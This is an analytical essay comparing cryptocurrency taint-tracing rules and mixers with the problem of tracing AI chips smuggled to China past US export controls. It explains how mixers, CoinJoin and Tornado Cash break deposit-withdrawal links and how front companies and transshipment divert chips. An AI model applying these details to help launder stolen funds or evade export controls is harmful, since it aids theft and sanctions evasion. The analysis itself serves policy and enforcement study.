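# Taint tracing and mixers: what the tracking of cryptocurrency predicts for tracing diverted AI chips

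## Bitcoin transactions, chip sales and the question a tracer asks

Taint tracing follows stolen or otherwise illicit cryptocurrency from one holder to the next. It works because every Bitcoin payment is public. Its main obstacle is the mixer, a service or protocol that pools coins from many users so that nobody can match withdrawals to deposits. Governments face a similar problem with AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models. The United States restricts who may have the most powerful chips, but some still reach Chinese buyers through resellers, warehouses and freight firms. These middlemen may make chips hard to trace, as mixers do with coins. Whether they do affects which chip-tracking schemes are worth building.

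### How a Bitcoin payment works

A Bitcoin user has a set of unspent outputs instead of a bank-style account. These are amounts that earlier transactions paid to addresses whose secret keys the user holds. An address is like an account number, except that anyone can create one instantly, for free and without giving a name. To pay someone, the user picks one or more unspent outputs as the inputs of a new transaction, signs for them with the matching keys, and lists the new outputs, each with an address and an amount.

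*Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2020) gives a simple case. Bob wants to pay Alice 0.5 bitcoins, and his savings sit in a single output of 50. He can't spend only part of an output, so he spends all 50 and creates two new outputs, one of 0.5 to Alice and one of 49.5 in change to an address of his own. Wallet software normally makes a new address for the change each time, so an onlooker sees payments to two unfamiliar addresses, with no label showing that one of them went back to Bob.

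All these transactions are recorded in the blockchain, a public file that users can only add to. Each input refers to the earlier output it spends, so the transactions form a graph in which a line connects each transaction to every later one that spends its outputs. Some lines join neighbouring blocks of the file and others span years. Most legitimate transactions have one or more inputs and two outputs, payment and change, and other patterns attract attention. When Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues drew the graph around known crimes, they found stolen bitcoin split into hundreds of tiny payments and, elsewhere, many small sums collected at one address, which they could sometimes link to illegal gambling sites.

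A tracer needs to know who owns each address and which input to a transaction paid for which output, but the Bitcoin ledger records neither. Analysts can partly identify owners by address clustering, which means inferring that several addresses belong to one owner. When different keys sign for the inputs to a transaction, analysts usually infer that one person held all the keys. Matching inputs to outputs is a separate problem. If three stolen bitcoins and seven legitimate ones enter a transaction with two outputs, the ledger doesn't show where the stolen three went. Tracers have to choose a rule, such as marking everything that comes out as tainted, marking a fraction of it, or assuming that coins leave in the order they arrived. The claim by Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues that every satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) has its own public history is true only after someone has chosen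 such a rule.

### How a chip reaches a data centre

Most of the chips at issue come from NVIDIA. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, and all the evidence of smuggling they found involved its products. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year.

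NVIDIA designs the chips and other firms make them. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) used company filings to work out the steps. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the chip, specialist firms test and package it, NVIDIA checks it, and an electronics manufacturer such as Foxconn turns it into a finished product. Grunewald and Aird thought large-scale diversion before the first sale was unlikely, because a chip designer has to watch its supply chain closely just to ship on time. If they are right, the tracer's difficulties begin with the first sale.

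The first buyer is often a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which builds the chips into servers, typically eight to a machine. A large buyer, such as a cloud company, usually negotiates with the server maker and NVIDIA together, and NVIDIA influences how many chips each buyer gets. A small buyer can go to a distributor and have little or no contact with NVIDIA. Distributors may also supply resellers of chips or servers, and there can be several resellers between the distributor and the data-centre operator. There is also a market for used and surplus chips, though Grunewald and Aird doubted that it could supply large numbers of recent models.

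NVIDIA's accounts show that the first buyer of its products can be in a different place from the end customer. Direct customers buy from NVIDIA, and indirect customers buy its products through them. *Segment Information*, a note in NVIDIA's annual report for the year to January 2026, attributes $42.3 billion of revenue to customers headquartered in Taiwan, but states that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. NVIDIA estimates that 76 percent of the data-centre part of that revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Even for ordinary sales like these, the company gives only an estimate of the final destination.

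Shipping adds more parties between seller and buyer. A shipment may pause in a port's customs area without formally entering the country, a practice called transshipment. The reasons are usually ordinary, such as a change from ship to aircraft, a change of carrier, or a large load that has to be split. A consolidator combines several sellers' goods into one shipment. Grunewald and Aird point out that transshipment also gives smugglers an opportunity. Someone could order chips from the United States to Taiwan by way of Singapore, then send them elsewhere from Singapore.

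No shared ledger records these steps. Each firm has its own invoices and shipping papers, and little reason to ask for anyone else's. Under US law an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. The enforcing agency can impose civil penalties without proving that the firm knew of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that under these rules companies benefit from knowing as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, as long as they do the minimum checking needed to stay out of legal trouble.

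### Export controls and diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips from the United States, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needs a licence just as its parent does. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. Diversion means moving controlled goods to an unauthorised buyer or country. Companies with US headquarters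 are exempt from the added requirement if the required reports are filed.

The same rule also applies when no goods move. A data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence if it rents out a significant amount of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, this control applies even when a data centre changes its use long after the original export, the present holder had no part in that export, or the chip has been built into a foreign-made product. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the common name for NVIDIA's kind of chip.) So each new owner takes on the legal duty, whether or not the paperwork comes with the chip. Tracing hardware would not expose a breach of the remote-access control, because the chip can stay at its documented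 location.

Smugglers of the hardware itself tend to order through a front company, which poses as the real buyer in a country where the sale looks normal. The company then reexports the chips to China, sometimes under a false description. Chinese sellers have told reporters of shipments labelled as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist retell one case from the technology news site The Information. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data centre so that any NVIDIA inspector would find the chips there. The chips went to China some weeks later.

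The front company gave this buyer roughly what a fresh address gives a Bitcoin user, which is a new name on the record with no visible tie to the old one. Setting up a front company takes a little more than creating an address, typically a few thousand dollars and a few hours or days. Investigators can need years to find out what such a company was for.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips left by such routes in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They extrapolated the median from press reports and online listings, so it is a guess rather than a count of known cases.

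### The question in both trades

A coin tracer and a chip tracer both want to know who handled an item between two points. A Bitcoin tracer can work forwards from the outputs a thief took, following every later transaction that spends them, up to the latest block. The tracer can also work backwards from a coin someone holds now, following the inputs back, if necessary to the block in which the coin was created. The answer can have legal consequences. A theft victim normally still owns the coin and may sue for it. In many jurisdictions the authorities can seize a wallet that holds drug money, and the owner then has to prove which part of the money is legitimate.

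For chips, the backward search is more natural. An investigator might find a server in Shenzhen, read the serial numbers, and want to know which firms the chips passed through after leaving NVIDIA. Grunewald and Fist say that such an inquiry can lead directly to enforcement only if it produces the exporter's business identity, the legal identities of the people involved, and the serial numbers of the devices.

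Getting to the server is often the hard part. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. Chinese law and a US–Chinese agreement also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist contrast this with the war in Ukraine, where soldiers collected Russian equipment from the battlefield and outside researchers used it to uncover large-scale chip smuggling. Nobody in China has a comparable reason to collect the evidence.

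A forward search is harder to start for chips than for bitcoins. A theft of bitcoins is a transaction in the ledger, so the tracer knows which outputs to start from. A diverted chip is legal when it leaves its maker and becomes illicit at some later sale or border crossing that the authorities probably did not see. A tracer of chips would therefore have to start from a buyer who looks suspicious, or follow every chip and wait for some to be diverted.

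### Six conditions for a mixer

Six conditions describe the setting in which a mixer defeats tracing. A chip intermediary, such as a reseller, would have to work in much the same setting to have the same effect, so being a middleman is not enough. The conditions are an inference from how mixers and chip sales work, and no published source appears to set them out together.

1. Complete record. Every transfer outside the intermediary leaves a record that the tracer can read, so the intermediary is the only gap. A coin's history is public up to its deposit in a mixer and public again from the withdrawal onwards; a chip would need a readable invoice for every sale before and after the reseller.

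2. Interchangeable units. The customer does not care which unit comes back. One bitcoin pays a debt as well as another, and a buyer of eight-chip servers may be equally content with any machine of the right model.

3. Conserved totals. No more can leave the intermediary than entered it. A mixer with deposits of 100 bitcoins cannot pay out 101, and a warehouse that has received 40 servers cannot ship 41, whatever its papers say.

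4. Shared pool. Honest and illicit goods go through together. If only thieves used a mixer, every withdrawal from it would be suspect, just as every crate would be if a consolidator worked for smugglers alone.

5. No later inspection. Nobody can examine a unit afterwards and learn where it has been. A withdrawn coin has no history beyond what the ledger shows, whereas AI chips, as Grunewald and Fist observe, are digital computers, and a designer can build in functions that help to prove where they are.

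6. Controlled exit. The holder must sooner or later pass someone who checks. A thief who wants dollars will usually have to sell the coins through an exchange, which can ask where they came from; the equivalent for chips would be a customs post, a repair desk or some other point that the hardware cannot avoid.

Interchangeable units, a shared pool and the lack of later inspection hide a coin inside a mixer, so if chips fail to meet any of these conditions, they should be easier to trace than mixed coins in that respect. A complete record, conserved totals and a controlled exit instead help the tracer, who can use them to work out which deposits might have funded a withdrawal and can wait at the exchange for the money to arrive. If the chip trade lacks these aids, a reseller with poor records could hide more than a mixer does, even without cryptography.

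## Three rules for assigning taint when funds are pooled

When a transaction combines stolen bitcoins with clean ones, the tracer needs a rule for dividing the taint among the outputs. Researchers have mostly used three, called poison, haircut and first-in-first-out (FIFO). On the same ledger, one rule can taint most of Bitcoin's users while another taints only about one in a hundred.

### How the rules work

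Möser, Böhme and Breuker named the poison and haircut rules in *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions* (2014). They imagined governments publishing blacklists of stolen bitcoins, and asked how much of a later payment a blacklist should void if only some of the bitcoins funding it were stolen.

Let v be the value of an input or output and t its tainted fraction, from 0 for clean to 1 for wholly stolen. The rules are then:

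- Poison: if any input has t above 0, every output gets t = 1.
- Haircut: every output gets the average taint of the inputs, weighted by value, so t = (v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + …) / (v₁ + v₂ + …).
- FIFO: lay the inputs end to end in the order listed, lay the outputs end to end beside them, and give each stretch of output the taint of the stretch of input next to it.

Suppose a transaction has two inputs, 3 stolen bitcoins followed by 7 clean ones, and makes two payments, of 9 and 1. (Real transactions also pay a small fee, ignored here.)

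| Rule | Tainted coins in the payment of 9 | Tainted coins in the payment of 1 | Total tainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Haircut | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| FIFO | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Under FIFO, the payment of 9 takes the 3 stolen coins and the first 6 clean ones, which leaves a clean coin for the payment of 1. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (Tironsakkul, Maarek and colleagues, 2019) works through the same example with the clean coins listed first. The payment of 9 then contains only 2 stolen coins, and the third goes to the payment of 1. So the order in which the sender listed the inputs determines whether the recipient of the single coin holds stolen property. The order makes no difference under poison or haircut.

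The tainted total grows only under poison. In an example by Möser and colleagues, a theft of 7 bitcoins voids 20 after a few merges under poison, while the voided total stays at 7 under haircut. The defence of poison is that clean coins become tainted only if their owner spends them together with dirty ones, so a saboteur can't ruin someone's savings just by sending dirty coins to their address. But this protects only people who know which of their coins are dirty, and a victim may report a theft after the stolen coins have passed to someone honest.

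### What repeated merging does

Haircut keeps the total taint constant but spreads it over more coins with each merge. If the ten coins from the example, which are 30 percent tainted, are merged ten times, each time with a clean sum as large as the current one, the tainted fraction halves each time and ends at 0.3 / 2¹⁰, or about 0.03 percent. The sum has then grown to 10,240 bitcoins and still contains 3 stolen ones. Poison would count all 10,240 as stolen. Under FIFO, the 3 stolen coins stay whole and the tracer can locate them in the sum.

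A blacklist could ignore very small fractions, but thieves would then dilute their coins to get below the threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent, the coins in the example would pass after five merges. Those merges take 310 clean bitcoins, more than most thieves have, but an exchange or mixer that pools its customers' deposits could supply them in its normal business.

*Towards Deanonymization of Mixing Services in Bitcoin* (Castaño Arango, Luna-Garcia and colleagues) also calls haircut weak against peeling chains, in which the holder pays out a little at a time and passes the remainder to a new address. The paper argues that the taint score falls as the chain gets longer. By the formula above, that is wrong for a chain of pure splits, because both outputs of a split keep the full tainted fraction. The fraction falls only if the holder also merges in cleaner coins.

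### From an 1816 bank case to Bitcoin

FIFO goes back to a dispute over a failed bank. A Mr Clayton had an account with a bank whose partners were personally liable for its debts. One of them, William Devaynes, died in 1809, when the bank owed Clayton about £1,700. Clayton went on paying in and drawing out until the bank failed in 1810, and then sought the old balance from Devaynes's estate. Since the death he had withdrawn more than £1,700, so the court had to decide whether those withdrawals had used up the old balance or the money he paid in later.

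In 1816 the judge, Sir William Grant, decided for the estate. He reasoned that a bank account is one blended fund, and that unless the parties arrange otherwise, a court should presume that the first money paid in is the first drawn out. Clayton's withdrawals had therefore cleared the old debt. Grant was inferring what a banker and a customer would have intended, and the pooled money all belonged to one customer. When a thief combines a victim's coins with someone else's, the coins have different owners, and there is no banker and customer whose intentions a court could infer.

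In 2018, David Fox, a law professor at Edinburgh, pointed the case out to Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. *Making Bitcoin Legal* (Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, 2018) then argued that the law already had the right rule for pooled bitcoins, and that tracers who used the haircut rule were wrong in both law and engineering.

Their engineering argument was that FIFO is reversible. It gives each satoshi exactly one predecessor, so a tracer can start from any coin and work back to the block that created it. Under haircut, the same search leads back to every ancestor, each with a fractional share. Reversibility is convenient, but it isn't evidence that FIFO finds the right coins, because last-in-first-out (LIFO) and a rule that pairs satoshis at random are just as reversible.

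Clayton's deposits had dates, but a Bitcoin transaction spends all its inputs at once, so "first" can only mean first in the transaction's list of inputs. Tironsakkul and colleagues point out that the sender can put this list in any order. A thief who expects investigators to use FIFO can therefore choose which output receives the taint.

### Runs on the real ledger

The Cambridge group ran haircut and FIFO over the Bitcoin ledger twice. The first run started from 132 well-publicised crimes and went up to 2016. The second started from 56 thefts. *Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) also gives 2016 as the end date for this run, but the group's conference slides give 2018. Both runs included the theft of 46,653 bitcoins from the hosting company Linode in 2012 and a 2014 theft that closed Flexcoin, which had called itself the first bitcoin bank.

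| Theft and run | Addresses tainted under haircut | Addresses tainted under FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Linode, first run | 2,694,051 (almost 5%) | 371,544 (0.67%) |
| Linode, second run | 16,855,619 (93%) | 245,120 (1.35%) |
| Flexcoin, first run | 1,429,794 | 18,208 |
| Flexcoin, second run | 10,421,112 (57%) | 15,265 |

The haircut results differ greatly between the two runs. For Linode, haircut tainted one address in twenty in the first run and nearly all of them in the second. The percentages imply roughly 54 million addresses in the first run and 18 million in the second, so the group must have counted addresses differently. FIFO tainted far fewer addresses in every case, but the gap ranges from a factor of 7 (Linode, first run) to almost 700 (Flexcoin, second run), so no single ratio is reliable. Anderson and colleagues also found in the first run that 72 percent of addresses with money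 in them had no taint under FIFO, compared with fewer than 24 percent under haircut.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues used the poison and haircut rules to trace taint from a couple of major 2014 thefts and found that by 2017 it had reached more than 90 percent of active wallets. In their view, this rules out haircut as a way to compensate victims. If about 9 percent of bitcoins are stolen and nearly everyone holds a share of them, confiscating the tainted shares would be much like a 9 percent tax on all users.

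Counting tainted wallets makes haircut look worse than it is, because a wallet that is 0.03 percent tainted counts as much as one full of stolen coins. Poison and haircut always taint the same wallets, since any output with a tainted ancestor gets some taint under either rule. The 90 percent figure shows how quickly payments connect Bitcoin users, but it doesn't measure how much stolen money a typical user holds.

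### Testing the rules on two thefts

A small tainted set helps an investigator only if it contains the right coins. Tironsakkul and colleagues noted that the field had no accepted way to check this, and tried to devise one. They reasoned that a thief would use fresh addresses, avoid reusing old ones, pay high fees for speed, move the money often, spread it over many addresses and send it to a service that could cash it out. They would judge a rule more accurate if the trail it produced matched this behaviour more closely.

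They chose two thefts. A hacker took 7,170 bitcoins from the Chinese exchange Bter in February 2015. Another thief robbed the gambling site Betcoin in April 2012 but did not start distributing the coins until 2013. For comparison, they picked 25 ordinary transactions for Bter and 14 for Betcoin, matched to the thief's first transfer by date, value and number of addresses. They followed every trail for 15 days, stopping early at any address among the busiest 1 percent, which they assumed belonged to an exchange or other service.

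Besides poison, haircut and FIFO, they tested LIFO and a new rule, taint-in-highest-out (TIHO). TIHO assigns the taint to the largest output, on the theory that smaller outputs are usually change.

| Rule | Addresses tainted, Bter | Addresses tainted, Betcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Poison or haircut | 1,128,107 | 44,245 |
| FIFO | 13,606 | 815 |
| LIFO | 11,685 | 755 |
| TIHO | 9,058 | 619 |

The signs of theft did not show which rule was best. Fresh addresses were more common in the theft trails than in the ordinary ones, as predicted, but only somewhat, and by less than expected. Reused addresses were rarer in the Bter trail than in the comparison group, but more common in the Betcoin trail. Under FIFO, LIFO and TIHO, the Bter trail averaged about 20 addresses per transaction, well above most of the comparison group, but the Betcoin trail did not stand out. Tironsakkul and colleagues suggest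 that thieves had fewer ways to hide their transactions in 2013. With only two thefts, it is hard to tell whether the results reflect the thieves' behaviour or the quality of the rules.

FIFO and LIFO tainted similar numbers of transactions, but even after 15 days each had tainted a considerable number that the other left clean. Tironsakkul and colleagues expected the results to differ completely over a longer period. The Cambridge runs showed that FIFO narrows the search. Here LIFO narrowed it about as much but often led to different transactions, so a narrow result is not evidence that the trace is accurate.

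Good test data are scarce. In 2013, Möser and colleagues looked for thefts to study and found nine with a public list of the transactions involved. They could date the public announcement for six, and the thief had moved the coins beforehand in only three of those. Commercial tracing services were also hard to check because they kept their methods private. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues bought reports from several services on coins already known to be suspect. One service returned "scam alert: none" for a main address of Cryptolocker, an early ransomware program.

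### Whether there are true coins to find

Better data, such as a confession or an exchange's records, could establish who controls an output, but not which of the ten coins in the example are the stolen three, because there is no fact of the matter. The transaction uses up two inputs and creates two outputs, and nothing in Bitcoin's software ties a particular satoshi going in to one coming out, so the choice of rule decides who bears the loss.

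Much can depend on the choice of rule, as the High Court case *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024) shows. Fabrizio D'Aloia, a fraud victim, tried to trace his money to the Thai exchange Bitkub. The money was mostly in USDT, a token that the company Tether issues and pegs to the dollar. One wallet on the route held about 781,000 USDT when a payment of 183,000 arrived, supposedly including some of D'Aloia's money. Two small payments then went out, one small payment and another of 500,000 came in, and the next day 400,000 went to the next wallet on the route.

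Under FIFO, as the judge pointed out, none of that 400,000 came from the 183,000, because the opening balance more than covered it. Under haircut, applied at each step to the same figures, about 49,000 of the 400,000 came from the 183,000. Under poison, the whole 400,000 was tainted if the 183,000 was.

D'Aloia's expert witness said he was using FIFO, but he had often followed the next outgoing payment of at least the same size. The judge observed that FIFO "is not about choice" and found that D'Aloia had not shown that any of his money reached the Bitkub wallet. The law firm Stewarts writes in *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges* that the court could not rely on the expert's evidence because his method was unclear.

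The judgment also makes FIFO look less settled in English law than the Cambridge group had suggested. The judge accepted that courts can easily set FIFO aside, and that a claimant in a fraud case may use another method if proper evidence supports it and it treats all innocent claimants alike. One recognised alternative, the rolling charge, recalculates each contributor's share whenever money leaves the fund, much as haircut does. An English judge noted in 2014 that no English court had yet applied the rolling charge.

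FIFO does not apply between a victim and a wrongdoer. If the seven clean coins in the example belonged to the thief, and the thief used all ten to buy something, the victim could claim a proportionate share of the purchase or a charge over it for the missing money. FIFO matters only if the seven belonged to another innocent person. The Cambridge software could not make this distinction from the ledger alone, because the ledger does not show who is innocent.

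Lawyers had raised similar objections when Anderson announced the method on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, in 2018. Nicholas Bohm commented that Clayton's case sets only a presumption about running accounts, and doubted that software could easily apply such a flexible rule. Another reader wrote that German courts in money-laundering cases treat the whole of a mixed sum as contaminated, which amounts to the poison rule. Anderson replied that FIFO would supply the evidence that the parties could then use to argue their claims.

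### When a convention is enough

The best argument for FIFO is that it gives one answer, whether or not it finds the true coins. A court that returns stolen property needs such a rule because it has to order a particular person to hand something over. Andrew Kull, a law professor at the University of Texas whom the High Court quoted, calls FIFO "just a convention" and arbitrary, but as good as any other between two innocent people. Anderson added that honest people will learn not to use mixers if they may come away with someone else's stolen coin.

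This argument works for recovery if everyone knows the rule in advance and nobody can steer the result. Bitcoin meets neither condition. Countries disagree about the rule, and even about which payments are crimes, so Anderson and colleagues expected several competing blacklists. More seriously, although an arbitrary rule can still be fair between strangers, the sender controls the order of inputs under this one, so a thief could choose which stranger loses.

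A convention such as FIFO is also weaker evidence of guilt than of ownership. It can identify who must give up a coin, but that holder may have had nothing to do with the theft. Tironsakkul and colleagues make the same point about following coins to the end of the ledger, which on its own shows only who happened to hold them last.

Even when no mixer is involved, these rules often can't be applied because the blockchain doesn't record the transfer. After publishing their method, the Cambridge group invited theft victims to come forward, and all but one of those they spoke to had kept their bitcoins with an online service. These services typically track customers' balances in their own books, so when one customer pays another at the same exchange, the company changes two balances and nothing appears on the blockchain.

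A tracer doesn't need any of these rules if the units can be told apart. Anderson and colleagues give the example of ten sheep that stray into a neighbour's field. A Roman court would have let the owner take back any ten, but today's sheep carry electronic tags, so the owner can recover the right ones. The High Court heard evidence that Tether may be able to track each USDT individually. If so, D'Aloia could in principle have followed his own tokens through the pooled wallets, but nobody had produced the records. A chip with a readable serial number can also be identified individually, so a tracer would need one of these rules for a reseller's mixed stock only if the serial numbers were missing or false.

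## How mixers break the link between deposits and withdrawals

All the taint rules follow payments along the ledger, but the ledger does not show which deposit into a mixer paid for which withdrawal. There is a true answer, because somebody made each withdrawal, whereas with merged coins there is no fact about which ones are the stolen three. The main mixer designs are custodial mixers, joint transactions and smart-contract pools.

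### Custodial mixers

A custodial mixer is a business that takes customers' coins and later sends them different ones. *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (Tironsakkul, Maarek and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual steps. The customer sends coins to a receiving address that the mixer controls. The mixer then pays the customer's second address from a separate delivery address, using coins that came from someone else. No chain of transactions has to connect the deposit to the payout, so a tracer using poison, haircut or FIFO follows the deposited coins to wherever the mixer spends them next. In 15 test payments through nine mixers, taint analysis of this kind never reached the withdrawn coins.

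Some mixers pay customers with coins they held before the deposit arrived, so the payout can't descend from the deposit. ChipMixer, a service that police shut down, advertised addresses that it had funded in advance with sums from 0.001 to 4.096 bitcoins, each size double the one before. *Unmixing the mix* (Tippe and Deckers, 2025) explains that customers received these addresses in return for their deposits. *Tumbling Down the Stairs* describes 23 deposits that its researchers made to another mixer, Anonymixer, which starts paying out as soon as the network has confirmed a deposit. The mixer didn't move the deposited coins for an average of 795 blocks, or about five and a half days.

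The operator knows which payout belongs to which customer. The customer's privacy therefore depends on the operator being able and willing to destroy the records (Nadler and Schär 2023, *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*).

A warehouse that fills orders from whatever is on the shelf breaks the link between buyers and particular servers in much the same way. But a tracer who follows a server still finds whoever has it, which is the person export controls are concerned with, whereas following a coin through a custodial mixer leads to the wrong person.

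### Joint transactions

Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed CoinJoin in 2013, in a text that the Bitcoin Wiki reproduces. Several users build one transaction together, without having to hand over their coins to an operator. They agree on a standard output size, and each receives one output of that size plus any change. Each user signs only for their own inputs, after checking that the outputs are right, and the network rejects the transaction until everyone has signed.

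Suppose five people use a CoinJoin to get an output of 0.1 bitcoins each, and one of them puts in 0.37. Ignoring fees, that person gets 0.27 in change, which a tracer can match to the input by subtraction. The person's 0.1 could be any of the five equal outputs. Ordinary address clustering also gives the wrong result, because it treats the keys that signed for the inputs as one person's when they belong to five people.

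*Shared Send Untangling in Bitcoin* (Yanovich, Mischenko and Ostrovskiy, 2016) describes the problem as a graph with missing lines. The points are the inputs and outputs, whose amounts are public, and the tracer has to work out which inputs paid for which outputs. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each put in 0.25 bitcoins, and the outputs are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.15. Either of them could have made the single payment of 0.25, so the transaction has two readings. If Bob had put in 0.30 and the outputs were 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20, only one reading would fit. Yanovich and his co-authors examined about 10 million transactions and could separate about half of those that seemed to combine several people's payments. Mixers therefore depend on equal amounts. A serial number on a chip has the same effect as an amount that no other user shares.

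In the simplest version of CoinJoin, the users meet online to build the transaction, and all of them learn who owns which output. In the next simplest version, a server assembles the transaction, and only the server learns who owns which output. Maxwell also described a version with blind signatures, which let the server confirm that an output belongs to one of the participants without learning which one. In JoinMarket, a marketplace for joint transactions, the user who arranges the transaction knows who owns each output.

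Taint passes through a CoinJoin because the inputs and outputs are in the same transaction, but neither haircut nor FIFO shows who owns which output.

### Smart-contract pools

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold funds and release them under fixed rules. It runs on Ethereum, whose currency is ether, and on several similar networks. Each pool accepts deposits of only one size, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, explain that the fixed sizes prevent observers from matching deposits to withdrawals by amount.

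The contract has to pay only people who have made a deposit, and pay them only once, without identifying which deposit is theirs. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The person withdrawing proves that they know the secret behind one of the recorded deposits, without revealing which one.

Nadler and Schär give the steps:

1. The depositor chooses two secret random numbers, k and r, and computes C = H₁(k, r). H₁ is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The depositor sends C to the contract with the money, and the contract adds C to a public list.
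2. To withdraw, the user supplies a payout address, a second hash N = H₂(k), and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the user knows the k and r behind some C on the list, and that N comes from the same k.
3. The contract checks the proof, checks that nobody has used N before, and pays.

An observer who doesn't know the secret k can't connect N, the value published at withdrawal, to C, the value recorded at deposit. But the same deposit always produces the same N, so a second attempt to withdraw it fails. No operator has a list of which deposit matches which withdrawal, so the police have no such list to seize.

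### Counting the possible matches

Suppose n people each make one deposit of the same size into a pool, and n withdrawals follow. The first withdrawal could come from any of the n deposits, the second from any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, which gives n × (n − 1) × … × 1, or n!, possible matchings. If a particular deposit funded a particular withdrawal, the others can be matched in (n − 1)! ways. Without other evidence, all matchings are equally likely, so the probability that this deposit funded this withdrawal is (n − 1)! / n! = 1/n.

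As more users join a CoinJoin, the number of possible matchings between inputs and outputs grows much faster than the protection for any one user. The wallet company Samourai ran CoinJoins with five inputs and five equal outputs (Stütz, Stockinger et al., 2021, *Adoption and Actual Privacy of Decentralized CoinJoin Implementations in Bitcoin*). These can be matched in 120 ways, but a random guess about which input funded a given output is right one time in five. Users can mix their coins with those of more people by joining several transactions in succession. Maxwell calculated that 96 transactions of 32 inputs each, arranged in three stages, could mix the coins of 1,024 users.

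There are n! matchings only if every deposit comes before the first withdrawal, because nobody can withdraw money before depositing it. Otherwise, the number of matchings is the product of the number of unclaimed deposits in the pool just before each withdrawal. If two deposits are followed by a withdrawal, then a third deposit and two more withdrawals, there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 matchings instead of 6. The second withdrawal comes from the third deposit in two of these matchings and from each of the earlier deposits in one, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

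Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, turns unequal probabilities like these into a single number. If pᵢ is the probability that deposit i is the source, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the effective anonymity-set size is 2ᴴ. When n deposits are equally likely, this equals n. For 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, H is 1.5 and the effective size is 2.83, slightly below the three deposits in the set.

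Some matchings of inputs to outputs can be much more likely than others. Gavenda, Svenda and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for treating all matchings as equally likely, when wallet software rules some out and favours others (*Analysis of input-output mappings in coinjoin transactions with arbitrary values*). They simulated how the Wasabi wallet divides a user's money into outputs. For 29 percent of wallets, the simulation produced the actual outputs from the wallet's inputs on the first try.

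An effective size can still make a user look safer than they are. Suppose that one of 100 deposits has a probability of 1/2 and the other 99 share the rest equally. The entropy formula gives an effective size of about 20, but a tracer who picks the most likely deposit will be right half the time. *SoK* (Mariani, Perešíni and Homoliak, 2025), a review of 22 mixing systems, instead uses 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …). This gives about 4, a better warning, because squaring gives more weight to the most likely deposit.

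Mixers tend to advertise a larger number than either of these. In August 2022, Tornado Cash reported an anonymity set of 51,286 for its 1-ether pool. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2022) notes that this was simply the number of equal-sized deposits. Most of that money had already been withdrawn, and only 2,709 deposits were unclaimed at the end of the month, according to Nadler and Schär's figures. An observer can't tell which deposits remain, but older ones have had more chances to be withdrawn and are therefore less likely sources for a new withdrawal. If a large pool always holds about the same number of unclaimed deposits and all matchings are equally likely, the effective size settles at about 2.7 times that number, however many deposits have passed through. That would be about 7,400 for a steady 2,709.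 The real pool's balance varied, so this is only a rough guide to how much the advertised figure overstated the effective size.

### One hundred deposits, ten of them illicit

If a pool receives 100 equal deposits, 10 of them illicit, and then pays 100 withdrawals in random order, each taint rule gives a different result for a tracer who treats the pool as a single fund.

Under poison, the tracer flags all 100 withdrawals. That catches the ten illicit ones along with 90 honest ones.

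Haircut gives each of the 100 withdrawals a taint of 10 percent. This happens to equal the probability that any one of them is illicit, but a uniform taint gives the tracer no reason to investigate one before another.

If the illicit deposits were the 41st to the 50th, a tracer using FIFO accuses whoever made the 41st to the 50th withdrawals. Each of these withdrawals has a 10 percent chance of being illicit, so on average one accusation is right and nine are wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about 33 percent. Picking ten withdrawals at random would work equally well. FIFO does better only if people tend to withdraw in the order in which they deposited.

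Even a correct accusation shows only that the money came from one of the ten illicit deposits. If these came from ten different thefts, the tracer must match a withdrawal to its actual deposit to return the money to the right victim. FIFO makes 0.1 such matches on average.

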